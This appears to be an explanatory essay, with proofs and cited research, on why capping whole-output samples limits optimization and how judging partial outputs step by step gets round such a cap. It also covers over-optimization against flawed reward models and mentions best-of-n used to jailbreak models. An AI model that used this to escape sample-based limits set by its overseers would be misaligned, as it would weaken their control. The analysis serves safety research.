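# Why selecting whole outputs costs exponentially many samples and selecting step by step does not

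## Samples, steps and bits of selection

Optimization by selection means drawing several outputs, scoring them and keeping the best. It works on anything that produces varied outputs at random, and it is a common way to get better answers from a language model. When only finished outputs are scored, getting a rare result takes a great many draws. It takes far fewer if outputs can be scored while the model is still producing them, so that bad beginnings are dropped early. Anyone who wants to restrain an AI system by limiting its samples needs to know which of these procedures the system will use.

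*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the arithmetic with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. There are 100^10, or 10^20, combinations, and a blind search tries about half of them on average, which is 5 × 10^19 trials, or Simon's "fifty billion billion". If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the searcher needs only about fifty tries per dial, or five hundred in total. At one try per second, opening the intact safe would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe, while opening the defective one would take a little over eight minutes.

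The click works so well because the searcher can set each dial independently and never has to touch it again. Few real problems allow this. In a footnote, Simon credited the example to D. P. Simon and warned that it may overstate the saving, since it treats all arrangements as equally probable. Another example in the same essay shows a much smaller saving. Two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts, and the phone interrupts them with probability 1% at each part. One loses the whole unfinished watch at every interruption, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one in hand. Simon calculated that the first takes about four thousand times as long, compared with a factor of 10^17 for the safe. How much a searcher gains from judging parts evidently depends on the problem and on how good the clues are.

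### Generators and evaluators

A language model generates text much like someone setting the dials one after another. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it and repeats. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as just this operation, which takes a string and returns a random next token.

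The *base model* is the generator before any selection among its outputs. A *step* is one unit of output that the base model can draw and a judge can assess separately. The designer of the search chooses whether a step is a token, a sentence or a longer block. A *prefix* is a partial output, made up of the steps drawn so far.

An *outcome evaluator* scores finished outputs only. An answer key for a mathematics problem is one, and so is a learned model that reads a complete solution and estimates whether it is right. A *process evaluator* scores prefixes, and a learned one goes by the name of *process reward model*, or PRM. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reading of a PRM's score for a question q and the first k steps of a solution:

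$$r_k = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

This is a special case of the *value* of a prefix, which is the expected final score if the base model completes the output from there. Half-finished solutions have no answer key, so developers have to estimate this value. A common method, which *FunPRM* (2026) describes, is to have a model finish the same partial solution K times and record the fraction of completions that are correct. If six of eight are correct, the prefix gets 0.75, and the PRM learns to predict such numbers from the text alone.

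In their theorems, Botta and colleagues use a stricter, ideal verifier, which determines whether any acceptable completion of a prefix exists. This test clearly separates good prefixes from bad ones when the output is a string of brackets that must balance, but it would be nearly useless for ordinary reasoning, because a writer can recover from almost any bad opening by retracting it in the next sentence. Searching over ordinary reasoning requires knowing how *likely* the base model is to recover, which is why PRMs estimate probabilities.

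Outcome and process evaluators are easy to confuse. An outcome evaluator may read all the intermediate reasoning, but it learns from labels on final answers and gives one global score, as *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out. Using a process reward model, in turn, doesn't require searching step by step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) lists the standard ways to combine step scores into one score for the whole answer (taking the last score, the product or the minimum) and uses two of them to choose the best of eight finished answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers both this kind of re-ranking and guided search, in which the scores steer generation as it happens. The number of samples needed depends on whether the evaluation comes early enough to abandon a bad output before it is finished.

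A PRM also differs from Simon's safe in that its scores can be wrong, while the safe's clicks are reliable. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) starts from the observation that PRMs trained to predict value may score intermediate steps inaccurately. If a dial on the safe clicked at the wrong setting, the searcher would leave it there, move on to the next dial, and fail to open the safe.

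### Bits of selection

To compare searches one needs a unit for how much selecting went into a result. Take all the outputs at least as good as the one obtained, and let p be the probability that a single draw from the base model lands among them. The *bits of selection* are then

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

An output that one draw in 1,024 would equal or beat represents ten bits of selection, because 1,024 is 2^10. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (Wentworth, 2021) explains the unit through hiring. A test that half the candidates fail provides one bit. Adding a second, unrelated test that half of them fail makes two bits, and one candidate in four passes both. At k bits, an employer has to see about 2^k people to find one who passes. Testing everyone alive would provide roughly 34 bits, while the right combination of Simon's safe represents 66.

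The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this measure in *Optimization* (2008). It is calculated by counting the states that rank at least as high as the observed outcome, dividing by the total number of states and taking the logarithm, so a process with 20 bits of power can hit a one-in-a-million target. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he stressed that the figure is relative to some prior measure of what would happen without optimization. Here the base model supplies that prior measure. The same proof might represent 40 bits over a weak model and 3 bits over a strong one, so a bit count means little without knowing which model it is relative to.

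Commenters immediately objected that the measure ignores effort. Tim Tyler wrote under the first post that if nobody counts evaluations, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky held that measuring intelligence, as opposed to optimization power, requires dividing optimization power by the resources used. The omission is useful here because it lets us measure the result in bits, count the draws separately, and ask how the two are related.

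The relation can be very loose, as another exchange under *Measuring Optimization Power* shows. A commenter compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. In the second, the bits must form a pleasant-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings satisfy the first requirement, so a solution represents 9,999,999 bits of selection over random strings. Far more strings satisfy the second, so a song represents fewer bits, yet anybody can write a program for the first task in a minute. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder with random guesses and a black box for a tester. It looks easy to a person who sees how to turn "the global criterion of total success or failure into a local bit-fixer". The local test works like Simon's click, and no such test is at hand for the song. In the first task,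 a searcher who can test only whole strings needs on the order of 2^9,999,999 draws, while one who can compare each new bit with its neighbour, and redraw when they differ, needs about twenty million.

Botta and colleagues illustrate the same point with a small example that counts token draws. The base model emits D fair coin flips, and the target is the string of D zeros. A searcher who checks only complete strings draws D × 2^D tokens on average, while one who uses a perfect process evaluator and redraws each token until it is a zero draws 2D. For D = 10, the averages are 10,240 and 20 tokens to reach the same ten-bit string.

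### How far selection moves the outputs

Bits of selection describe one output. Researchers who study optimization more often describe the whole distribution from which outputs come, before selection and after. Write π(y) for the probability that the base model produces output y and q(y) for the probability that the selection procedure returns it. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

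$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Selection multiplies the probability of each output by some factor. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor over the outputs that the procedure returns. It is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in *nats* if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If selection changes nothing, the divergence is zero.

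The two measures agree in one simple case. Suppose a searcher keeps drawing until an output lands in a chosen set, such as the best 1/1,024 of what the base model produces. Every output in the set becomes 1,024 times as likely, and all other outputs can no longer occur. The logarithm of that increase is ten bits for every output in the set, so the average is also ten bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this case to explain why KL divergence is a reasonable measure of the amount of optimization.

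KL divergence can differ from the bits of selection behind an individual output because it is an average over outputs. For example, a procedure might draw from the base model half the time and from the best millionth of the model's outputs the other half. Its KL divergence is about nine bits, yet half of its outputs represent twenty bits of selection or more. A procedure with a modest KL divergence can therefore still produce many extreme outputs.

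Drawing many samples also does not guarantee a large divergence from the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) considers a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. *Best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and keeps the best, returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. But selection can at most double the probability of the good output, so the divergence stays below one bit however large n is. When the evaluator sees only whole outputs, n sets an upper limit on the divergence, and the actual divergence can easily be far smaller.

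### Movement that serves the goal

In the definition of bits, "at least as good" means good by whatever ranking the searcher used, so the number of bits doesn't measure the quality of the selected outputs. Keeping the longest of 1,024 answers and keeping the most accurate both exert ten bits of selection, with the same KL divergence. But if length and accuracy are unrelated in the base model's answers, keeping the longest doesn't improve accuracy.

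OpenAI's post uses KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization and the expected true score to measure how well that optimization served the goal. The true score is hard to observe in practice because the true goal is expensive to measure, so the searcher relies on an imperfect evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the true score observable by substituting a fixed reward model for the human judges. They trained a second reward model on the first one's labels, optimized against the second and tracked the score from the first. Optimizing too far against an imperfect evaluator can lead to *over-optimization*, in which selection keeps raising the evaluator's score while true quality stalls or falls. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes common symptoms, including wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well but don't help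 anyone.

True quality does not always rise, even at first. The result depends on the evaluator's errors. The dangerous errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are far more common than they would be if their probability fell exponentially with size. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes how training can then raise the evaluator's score while average true quality stays at the base model's level, with the whole gain coming from errors, even when the training objective penalizes KL divergence.

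If optimizing too hard against a flawed evaluator does harm, one might limit optimization, and the number of samples seems a convenient thing to limit because it is easy to count. For a searcher who judges only finished outputs, a cap of a thousand draws means about ten bits of selection in a typical run. But the searcher at the clicking safe obtained 66 bits with five hundred turns of a dial, which would count as a single attempt under a rule that counted only complete combinations. A cap on complete samples therefore does not, by itself, limit optimization by a searcher who gets feedback before an output is finished.

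## The case that limiting samples limits optimization

A cap on samples restrains a searcher who can score only finished outputs, because a failed sample doesn't make the next one more likely to succeed. The case for a cap rests on a few consequences of this, most of which take only a line or two to prove.

### The price of a rare output

Let p be the probability that one draw from the base model is acceptable, and let E be the average number of draws until the searcher gets an acceptable one. The searcher always pays for one draw, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start. So

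$$E = 1 + (1-p)\,E, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

At k bits of selection, each draw succeeds with probability p = 2^-k, so a search takes 2^k draws on average, though some take much longer. The chance that n draws all miss is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), so a search limited to 2^k draws fails about 37% of the time. A 95% chance of success requires np = ln 20 ≈ 3, or about 3 × 2^k draws.

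A price makes these numbers easier to grasp. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt to fix real software bugs, at $0.0072 per attempt. At that price the bill would be:

| Bits of selection | Average draws | Draws for a 95% chance | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 3,070 | $7 |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | about 3.14 million | $7,500 |
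| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 3.3 trillion | $7.9 billion |

Each extra bit doubles the bill. If sampling became a thousand times cheaper, the same money would buy only about ten more bits.

Beirami and colleagues call this procedure *rewind-and-repeat*. Its KL divergence is exactly k bits, so the average number of draws is exponential in the divergence too. They also show that a monitor who sees only the number of draws, M, can estimate the divergence in nats without bias by computing 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1).

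### The most that n draws can do

Best-of-n fixes the number of draws in advance. It can return an output y only if y turns up among the n draws. Each draw produces y with probability π(y), so the chance that at least one of them does is at most n times that. Writing q(y) for the probability that best-of-n returns y,

$$q(y) \le n\,\pi(y)$$

The bound holds for any set of outputs and any evaluator, even one that is random or designed by an adversary. If a base model writes working malware in one answer out of a billion, no way of choosing among 1,000 answers can raise that rate above one in a million.

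Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived exactly how best-of-n changes an output's probability. It multiplies the base probability by two factors. The first is the probability that a random draw scores no higher than this output, raised to the power n − 1. This factor is never more than 1, and for poor outputs it shrinks exponentially as n grows. The second corrects for duplicates among the draws and lies between 1 and n. It is close to n when the output is so rare that it is unlikely to be drawn twice.

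Best-of-n can therefore lower an output's probability by a much larger factor than it can raise it. With ten draws, a rare output of median quality becomes about fifty times less likely, while the best output becomes at most ten times as likely.

The bound also applies to lucky runs. The best of 1,024 draws typically represents about ten bits of selection, but it could represent more. The chance that it represents at least twenty bits, meaning it lies in the top 2^-20 of the base model's outputs, is at most 1,024/2^20, or one in 1,024. Each additional bit of selection halves this maximum chance.

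### The distance from the base model

Since best-of-n never multiplies an output's probability by more than n, its KL divergence never exceeds log n. Researchers often use a more precise formula, in nats:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by replacing each output with its rank u, the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is therefore also the factor by which selection multiplies the base model's density at u. The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the winning draw, ln u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

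With n = 1,024, the result is 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits. This is less than log2 n, which is 10, because best-of-n makes only an output at the very top 1,024 times as likely, and the winner is usually a little below the top. In 37% of runs, none of the 1,024 draws falls in the best 1/1,024 of the base model's outputs, and best-of-n returns something worse. Drawing until an output does fall there also takes 1,024 draws on average, but it always returns an output from that top fraction and so reaches the full 10 bits.

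Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that all draws are different, and any repeated draws are wasted. In their model with two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never reach one bit, but the formula gives 8.6 bits at n = 1,024 and keeps growing with n.

The formula's error is negligible if every output is very improbable. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, which is about 0.002 for 1,024 draws and a δ of one in a billion. Long answers often meet this condition, but short factual ones don't. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula quite inaccurate at around twenty draws.

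They also constructed a model whose three best outputs have probabilities of one in ten, one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. The true divergence levels off between discoveries of these outputs and rises again at around a thousand and a hundred thousand draws, a pattern the smooth formula misses. These errors are safe for someone relying on a cap, because the formula can only overstate how far best-of-n has moved the outputs.

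Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n has essentially the best possible trade-off between KL divergence from the base model and win rate, which is how often its output beats a fresh draw from that model. No other method can achieve a much higher win rate at the same divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's win rate is at most n/(n + 1), so it wins at most 90% of comparisons with nine draws and at most 99% with ninety-nine.

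### How slowly the score rises

Scores often grow even more slowly than bits. Suppose the base model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the n scores X₁ to Xₙ. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest score is at most the sum of the exponentials of all n scores times t. The average of that sum is n·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials,

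$$E[\max_i X_i] \le \frac{\ln n}{t} + \frac{t}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). For 2^10 draws the bound is 3.7 standard deviations (the true average is about 3.2), for 2^20 it is 5.3 and for 2^40 it is 7.4. Increasing the number of draws a billionfold, from a thousand to a trillion, only doubles the bound.

This result assumes normally distributed scores, while the factor-n bound holds for any distribution. If extreme scores are more common, the maximum grows faster. With exponentially distributed scores it grows like ln n, and with heavier tails it can grow like a power of n. A cap on samples therefore limits how improbable the selected output is, but its score and the harm it could do depend on which outputs lie in the tail.

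### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor based a proposal for safer AI on the same kind of bound while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI. In the usual theoretical model, an ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. If its utility function leaves out something people care about, that action may be terrible. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might do so in a way that causes a crash.

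Taylor's alternative, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, is the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution over actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, measured by probability under the base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%.

This makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which may be zero but not negative, and write γ for the base distribution and P for the quantilizer's distribution. Then

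$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

So the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. This bound holds even if nobody knows what c is, which matters because the designer couldn't write down everything that could go wrong. A maximizer has no such guarantee, since it may put all its probability on one action that the base distribution almost never produces.

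Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep harm this low. To meet the guarantee, a strategy can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q, so the most useful strategy multiplies probabilities by the full 1/q, starting with the best actions, until they add up to 1.

Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee. The output it returns cannot do more harm than all n draws would do together, so a cap of n samples limits expected harm to n times that of a single draw, as quantilizing with q = 1/n does. Sampling is also a straightforward way to build a quantilizer. If the designer knows the score that marks the top fraction q, the system can draw until an output reaches that score, which takes 1/q draws on average.

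### From the bound to a rule

A cap on samples is attractive as a safety limit because a developer can count draws without understanding the system's goal or examining its evaluator, and the resulting bound covers even harms that nobody has thought of. The alternative, checking that the evaluator is right about everything that matters, is much harder.

The general rule that limiting an AI system's samples limits its optimization, and hence its danger, is an inference from narrower published results. Taylor's conclusion concerns an agent that quantilizes by design, over a distribution its designers have reason to trust. Beirami and colleagues suggest that their bound may help compliance and risk teams guarantee that a deployed system stays close to a safe reference model. Sessa and colleagues compare n to the strength of the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point in ordinary training,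 and warn that too large an n will eventually lead to over-optimization. The general rule holds only if the system judges only whole outputs, somebody counts every draw, and the base model is safe enough for a factor of n to be tolerable.

The last requirement can easily fail. Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs are harmful. With a cap of 1,000 samples, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful output is 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. A hostile evaluator would find a harmful output in almost every run. Beirami and colleagues point out that people already use best-of-n this way to *jailbreak* models, getting them to produce what their developers trained them to refuse. A cap of n samples protects against a harm only if n is well below 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of causing it.

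MIRI lists similar limits for quantilizers, which depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad results. The base level of harm is already high there, so a guarantee of at most a hundred times that harm isn't useful. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly over many decisions in a row, so the guarantee here is for a single decision.

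### The same cap on a better model

All these bounds compare the selected outputs with the base model's own outputs, so a better base model reaches harder goals under the same cap on samples. This is a serious objection to treating any fixed number of samples as safe. Experiments with repeated sampling show how large the effect is.

Brown and colleagues measured *coverage*, the fraction of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts instead of one. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems.

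A weak model with many samples can outperform a strong one with a single sample, and a stronger model can match a weaker one with fewer samples. When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples, models of the same family had curves of much the same shape, shifted sideways. On a logarithmic axis, a sideways shift is a constant factor in samples, or a constant number of bits. If a new model's curve lies a factor of 100 to the left, the new model achieves with ten samples the coverage that the old one achieved with a thousand. A cap of a thousand samples on the new model is then in effect a cap of a hundred thousand on the old one.

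All eight Pythia models scored zero on the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' training included less code. For those models, the cap on attempts could have been far higher without changing the result.

Coverage rises smoothly with more samples, even though a rare output takes exponentially many samples to find, because coverage averages over problems of very different difficulty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the textbook formula 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the average success rate and n is the number of draws, overstates coverage whenever success rates differ between problems. Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 50% and the other half with probability 0.1%. The average is about 25%, so the formula predicts 94% coverage after ten draws. The true figure is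 about 50%, because ten draws solve nearly all the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones.

If many problems have small success rates, each increase in the sample budget solves a few more of them. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that when the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p^(α−1) near zero, the fraction left unsolved after k samples falls in proportion to k^(−α). With α = 1/2, halving the unsolved fraction takes four times as many samples. An individual problem with success rate p still takes about 1/p samples to solve.

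Coverage measures how many problems a searcher with a perfect evaluator would solve. Without such an evaluator, extra samples can add almost nothing. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a learned evaluator, the largest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting plateaus because the vote settles on the model's most common answer as samples accumulate. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to select it.

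Later tests on harder problems confirm that a ceiling can be specific to one model. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers are too complicated to guess. One run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. The first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added only 1.5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, however many runs it was given. Its researcher then ran GPT-5 another hundred times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

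Epoch AI acknowledges that a hundred failed samples cannot rule out a small chance of success. It gives the example of a problem that takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, or ten bits, so the model would need 709 samples for an even chance of solving the problem. If all ten chosen problems had been like this, the thousand extra samples would still have had a 38% chance of all failing.

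Better models passed such ceilings with very few samples. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, which then had 48 problems, all runs of earlier models had together solved 13. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, one run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no model had solved before. Sampling a single model more added fewer new solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes ten additional runs of the next model, which together solved one problem that no model had solved before. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning within a single run, which a cap that counts only finished answers doesn't account for either.

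A developer can also use selection to improve the base model. *BOND*, a method from Sessa and colleagues, trains a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have returned. Applying best-of-n to the trained model is then equivalent to applying best-of-n² to the original. With two draws at each stage, ten rounds of perfect training would match best-of-1,024. Real training is imperfect, but a rule that allows two draws per answer and restarts the count after each round would leave nearly all of this selection uncounted.

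The factor-n bound still holds, but a safe cap has to be set for a particular base model, using an estimate of how often that model does harm without any selection. That estimate also takes many samples. Suppose a developer wants harmful outputs in at most one run in a thousand under a cap of 1,024 samples. For the bound to guarantee this, the base model must produce harmful outputs no more than about once in a million samples. Confirming a rate that low by sampling, with 95% confidence, takes about three million draws with no harmful outputs.

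Extrapolating from a smaller test is risky. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem determine only n moments (averages of powers) of the distribution of success rates, however many problems the test contains. Many different distributions fit the same results but imply different outcomes for a larger number of attempts. A developer who has tried each prompt a hundred times can forecast the outcome of ten thousand tries only by assuming something about the rare cases, and must do so again for every new model.

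## The case that judging partial outputs defeats the limit

All these bounds assume the searcher sees a score only when an output is finished. A searcher who can judge prefixes can redraw a bad step and keep the good steps before it, so each failure wastes one step instead of a whole output. Twenty bits of selection can then take as few as forty single-step draws. If real systems can search this way, a cap loose enough for ordinary use barely limits optimization.

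### The price of k bits in H steps

Suppose an output has H steps and the searcher wants k bits of selection, with an equal share from each step. Given the steps accepted so far, a fresh draw of the next step is then good with probability 2^(−k/H). The searcher draws a step, has a process evaluator judge it, and redraws that step alone until it passes. Since a search with success probability p takes 1/p draws on average, each step takes 2^(k/H) draws, and the whole output takes

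$$H \times 2^{k/H}$$

step draws. A searcher who judges only finished outputs needs 2^k of them, each H steps long, which comes to H × 2^k step draws. With k = H = 20, the stepwise searcher makes 40 draws and the other makes 20,971,520. Forty steps are as much text as two complete outputs.

The saving depends on how finely the designer divides the output. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens and 20 bits of selection, distributed evenly along its length:

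| Steps | Bits per step | Average step draws | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.05 billion |
| 2 | 10 | 2,048 | 1.02 million |
| 4 | 5 | 128 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 115 | 1,150 |

A single checkpoint halfway through cuts the amount of text generated by a factor of a thousand. Finer steps reduce it further, but the number of draws eventually rises again, because every step takes at least one draw and one judgment.

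If each step supplies b bits, there are k/b steps of 2^b draws each, for a total of k × 2^b/b draws. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the minimum at b = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits per step. There 2^b equals e, and the total is e × ln 2 × k, or about 1.9k draws, so the number of draws grows in proportion to the number of bits instead of doubling with each one. Twenty bits take about 38 draws in 14 steps. Forty bits take about 75 step draws, but would have cost $7.9 billion with whole-output selection at the price of Brown and colleagues' bug-fixing attempts.

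The search takes the fewest draws when the bits are divided evenly among the steps. If step i requires b_i bits, the total number of draws is the sum of the 2^(b_i), and the hardest step dominates it. Suppose that one of the twenty steps requires 15 of the 20 bits, as the key idea of a proof might, and the other nineteen share the remaining five. The search then takes about 32,800 step draws, which is far more than the 40 for an even division but still about 640 times fewer than judging whole outputs requires.

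The factor-n bound loosens in the same way. Picking one of n candidates at each step can multiply the conditional probability of every step by up to n, and so the probability of a whole output of H steps by up to n^H. With two candidates at each of twenty steps, the limit is 2^20, so expected harm is guaranteed only to be at most about a million times the base model's. If a rule allows enough computation to generate 1,024 complete outputs of twenty steps each, using it to select among whole outputs can multiply an output's probability by at most 1,024, or ten bits. Using the same computation to select among 1,024 candidates at each step raises the limit to 1,024^20, or two hundred bits.

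### The proof for coin flips

In the coin-flip example from Botta and colleagues, only a string of D zeros is acceptable, and each call to the generator returns one token. Selecting whole outputs takes D × 2^D calls, while selecting step by step takes 2D. Both counts have short proofs.

Generating a complete string takes D calls, and the string is all zeros with probability 1/2^D. Getting the first all-zeros string therefore takes 2^D strings on average, or D × 2^D calls.

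In *tokenwise rejection sampling*, the searcher redraws each token until the process evaluator accepts it, which here means the token is a zero. Each draw is a zero with probability 1/2, so on average each position takes two calls and all D positions take 2D.

The number of calls is also far more predictable with stepwise selection. For D = 20, it averages 40 with a standard deviation of about 6, and 60 calls are enough in more than 99% of runs. For the whole-string search, the average and standard deviation are both about 21 million.

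With a perfect process evaluator, the searcher doesn't have to rely on luck. Botta and colleagues point out that it can try every possible next token at each position and keep one that the evaluator accepts. The number of evaluator calls is at most the vocabulary size times the length of the output, which is 50 million for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 500 tokens. That would be an inefficient way to obtain 20 bits, but 50 million calls would also suffice if the only acceptable answer had a base probability of 2^-8,000.

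### Reaching the same distribution

The two searches may not return the same outputs, so comparing them only by the number of samples they need is open to objection. Whole-output rejection keeps all acceptable outputs in the proportions in which the base model produces them, but tokenwise rejection with a yes-or-no evaluator does not.

Botta and colleagues show this with a target that accepts any string containing at least one zero. Seven of the eight strings of length three are acceptable, and whole-string rejection returns each with probability 1/7. In the stepwise search, the evaluator rejects nothing during the first two tokens, because a zero could still come later. If both are ones, it forces the third to be a zero. The string 110 therefore comes out with probability 1/4 and each of the other six with probability 1/8. The evaluator checks whether an acceptable completion exists, but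 not how likely the base model is to produce one.

Values supply exactly this information, as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove. Write π for the base model, q for the distribution the searcher wants, y_h for step h, y_{1:h} for the first h steps and V for the value of a prefix. Then

$$q(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1}) = \pi(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1}) \, \frac{V(y_{1:h})}{V(y_{1:h-1})}$$

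So a searcher who knows the values can correct the probabilities at each step. In the three-token example, the empty prefix has value 7/8, the chance that a random string is acceptable, and the prefix 1 has value 3/4. The corrected probability of starting with a one is therefore 1/2 × (3/4)/(7/8) = 3/7, which matches the fraction of acceptable strings that start with a one. Applying the same correction to the next two tokens gives 110 a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/7, as whole-string rejection does.

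The dials of Simon's safe are independent, but the formula also holds for steps that are not. The value of a prefix depends on everything in it, so a step that is good after one beginning can be bad after another. With true values, stepwise search reaches the same distribution as whole-output search and differs only in how many samples it needs.

### Two coverage ratios

Rohatgi and colleagues express the price of each method through a *coverage ratio*, the largest factor by which the wanted distribution exceeds the base model's. (This is unrelated to coverage in the sense of the fraction of problems solved.) One version takes the maximum over whole outputs y, the other over single steps, given the steps before them:

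$$C_{\text{whole}} = \max_{y} \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad C_{\text{step}} = \max_{h,\; y_{1:h}} \frac{q(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})}{\pi(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})}$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, whole-output rejection needs a number of generations proportional to C_whole, while stepwise rejection with true values needs a number of step draws proportional to H × C_step. The single-step ratio C_step is never larger than the whole-output ratio C_whole and may be much smaller. In the coin-flip example, C_whole is 2^H and C_step is 2.

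The earlier calculation is the special case where the searcher wants acceptable outputs and the base model produces one with probability 2^-k. Selection then makes each acceptable output 2^k times as likely, so C_whole = 2^k. The factors for the H steps of any acceptable output must multiply to 2^k, so at least one is 2^(k/H) or more. If they are all equal, each is 2^(k/H), and H × C_step = H × 2^(k/H).

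Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that can only draw and score whole outputs, however clever, needs a number of scores proportional to C_whole, in the worst case, to come close to the wanted distribution. Their proof picks a random set of good strings that makes up a fraction 10/C of all strings, where C is an upper limit on the whole-output ratio. A searcher that scores C/40 strings has at most a one-in-four chance of finding a good one. Otherwise all its scores are zero, as they would be if there were no good strings, so it can't distinguish the two situations. With C at a million, 25,000 scores are not enough. The case for a sample cap is therefore sound for searchers restricted to finished outputs, and the argument against it depends entirely on judging prefixes.

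### Why divergences add and costs multiply

The KL divergence of a whole output is the sum of the divergences of its steps. This is the *chain rule*, which in the same notation reads

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:h-1} \sim q}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid y_{1:h-1}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid y_{1:h-1})\big) \Big]$$

The total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step because the probability of an output is the product of the conditional probabilities of its steps, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. In the example with twenty coin flips, selection doubles the probability of the right token at each position, so each position contributes one bit. The total is twenty bits for both searches, since both return the same string.

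The whole-output searcher needs all twenty flips to come out right in the same attempt. Each flip has a one-in-two chance, so this takes 2^20 attempts on average. The stepwise searcher can get the flips right one at a time. Each flip takes two draws on average, so all twenty take an average of 40 draws.

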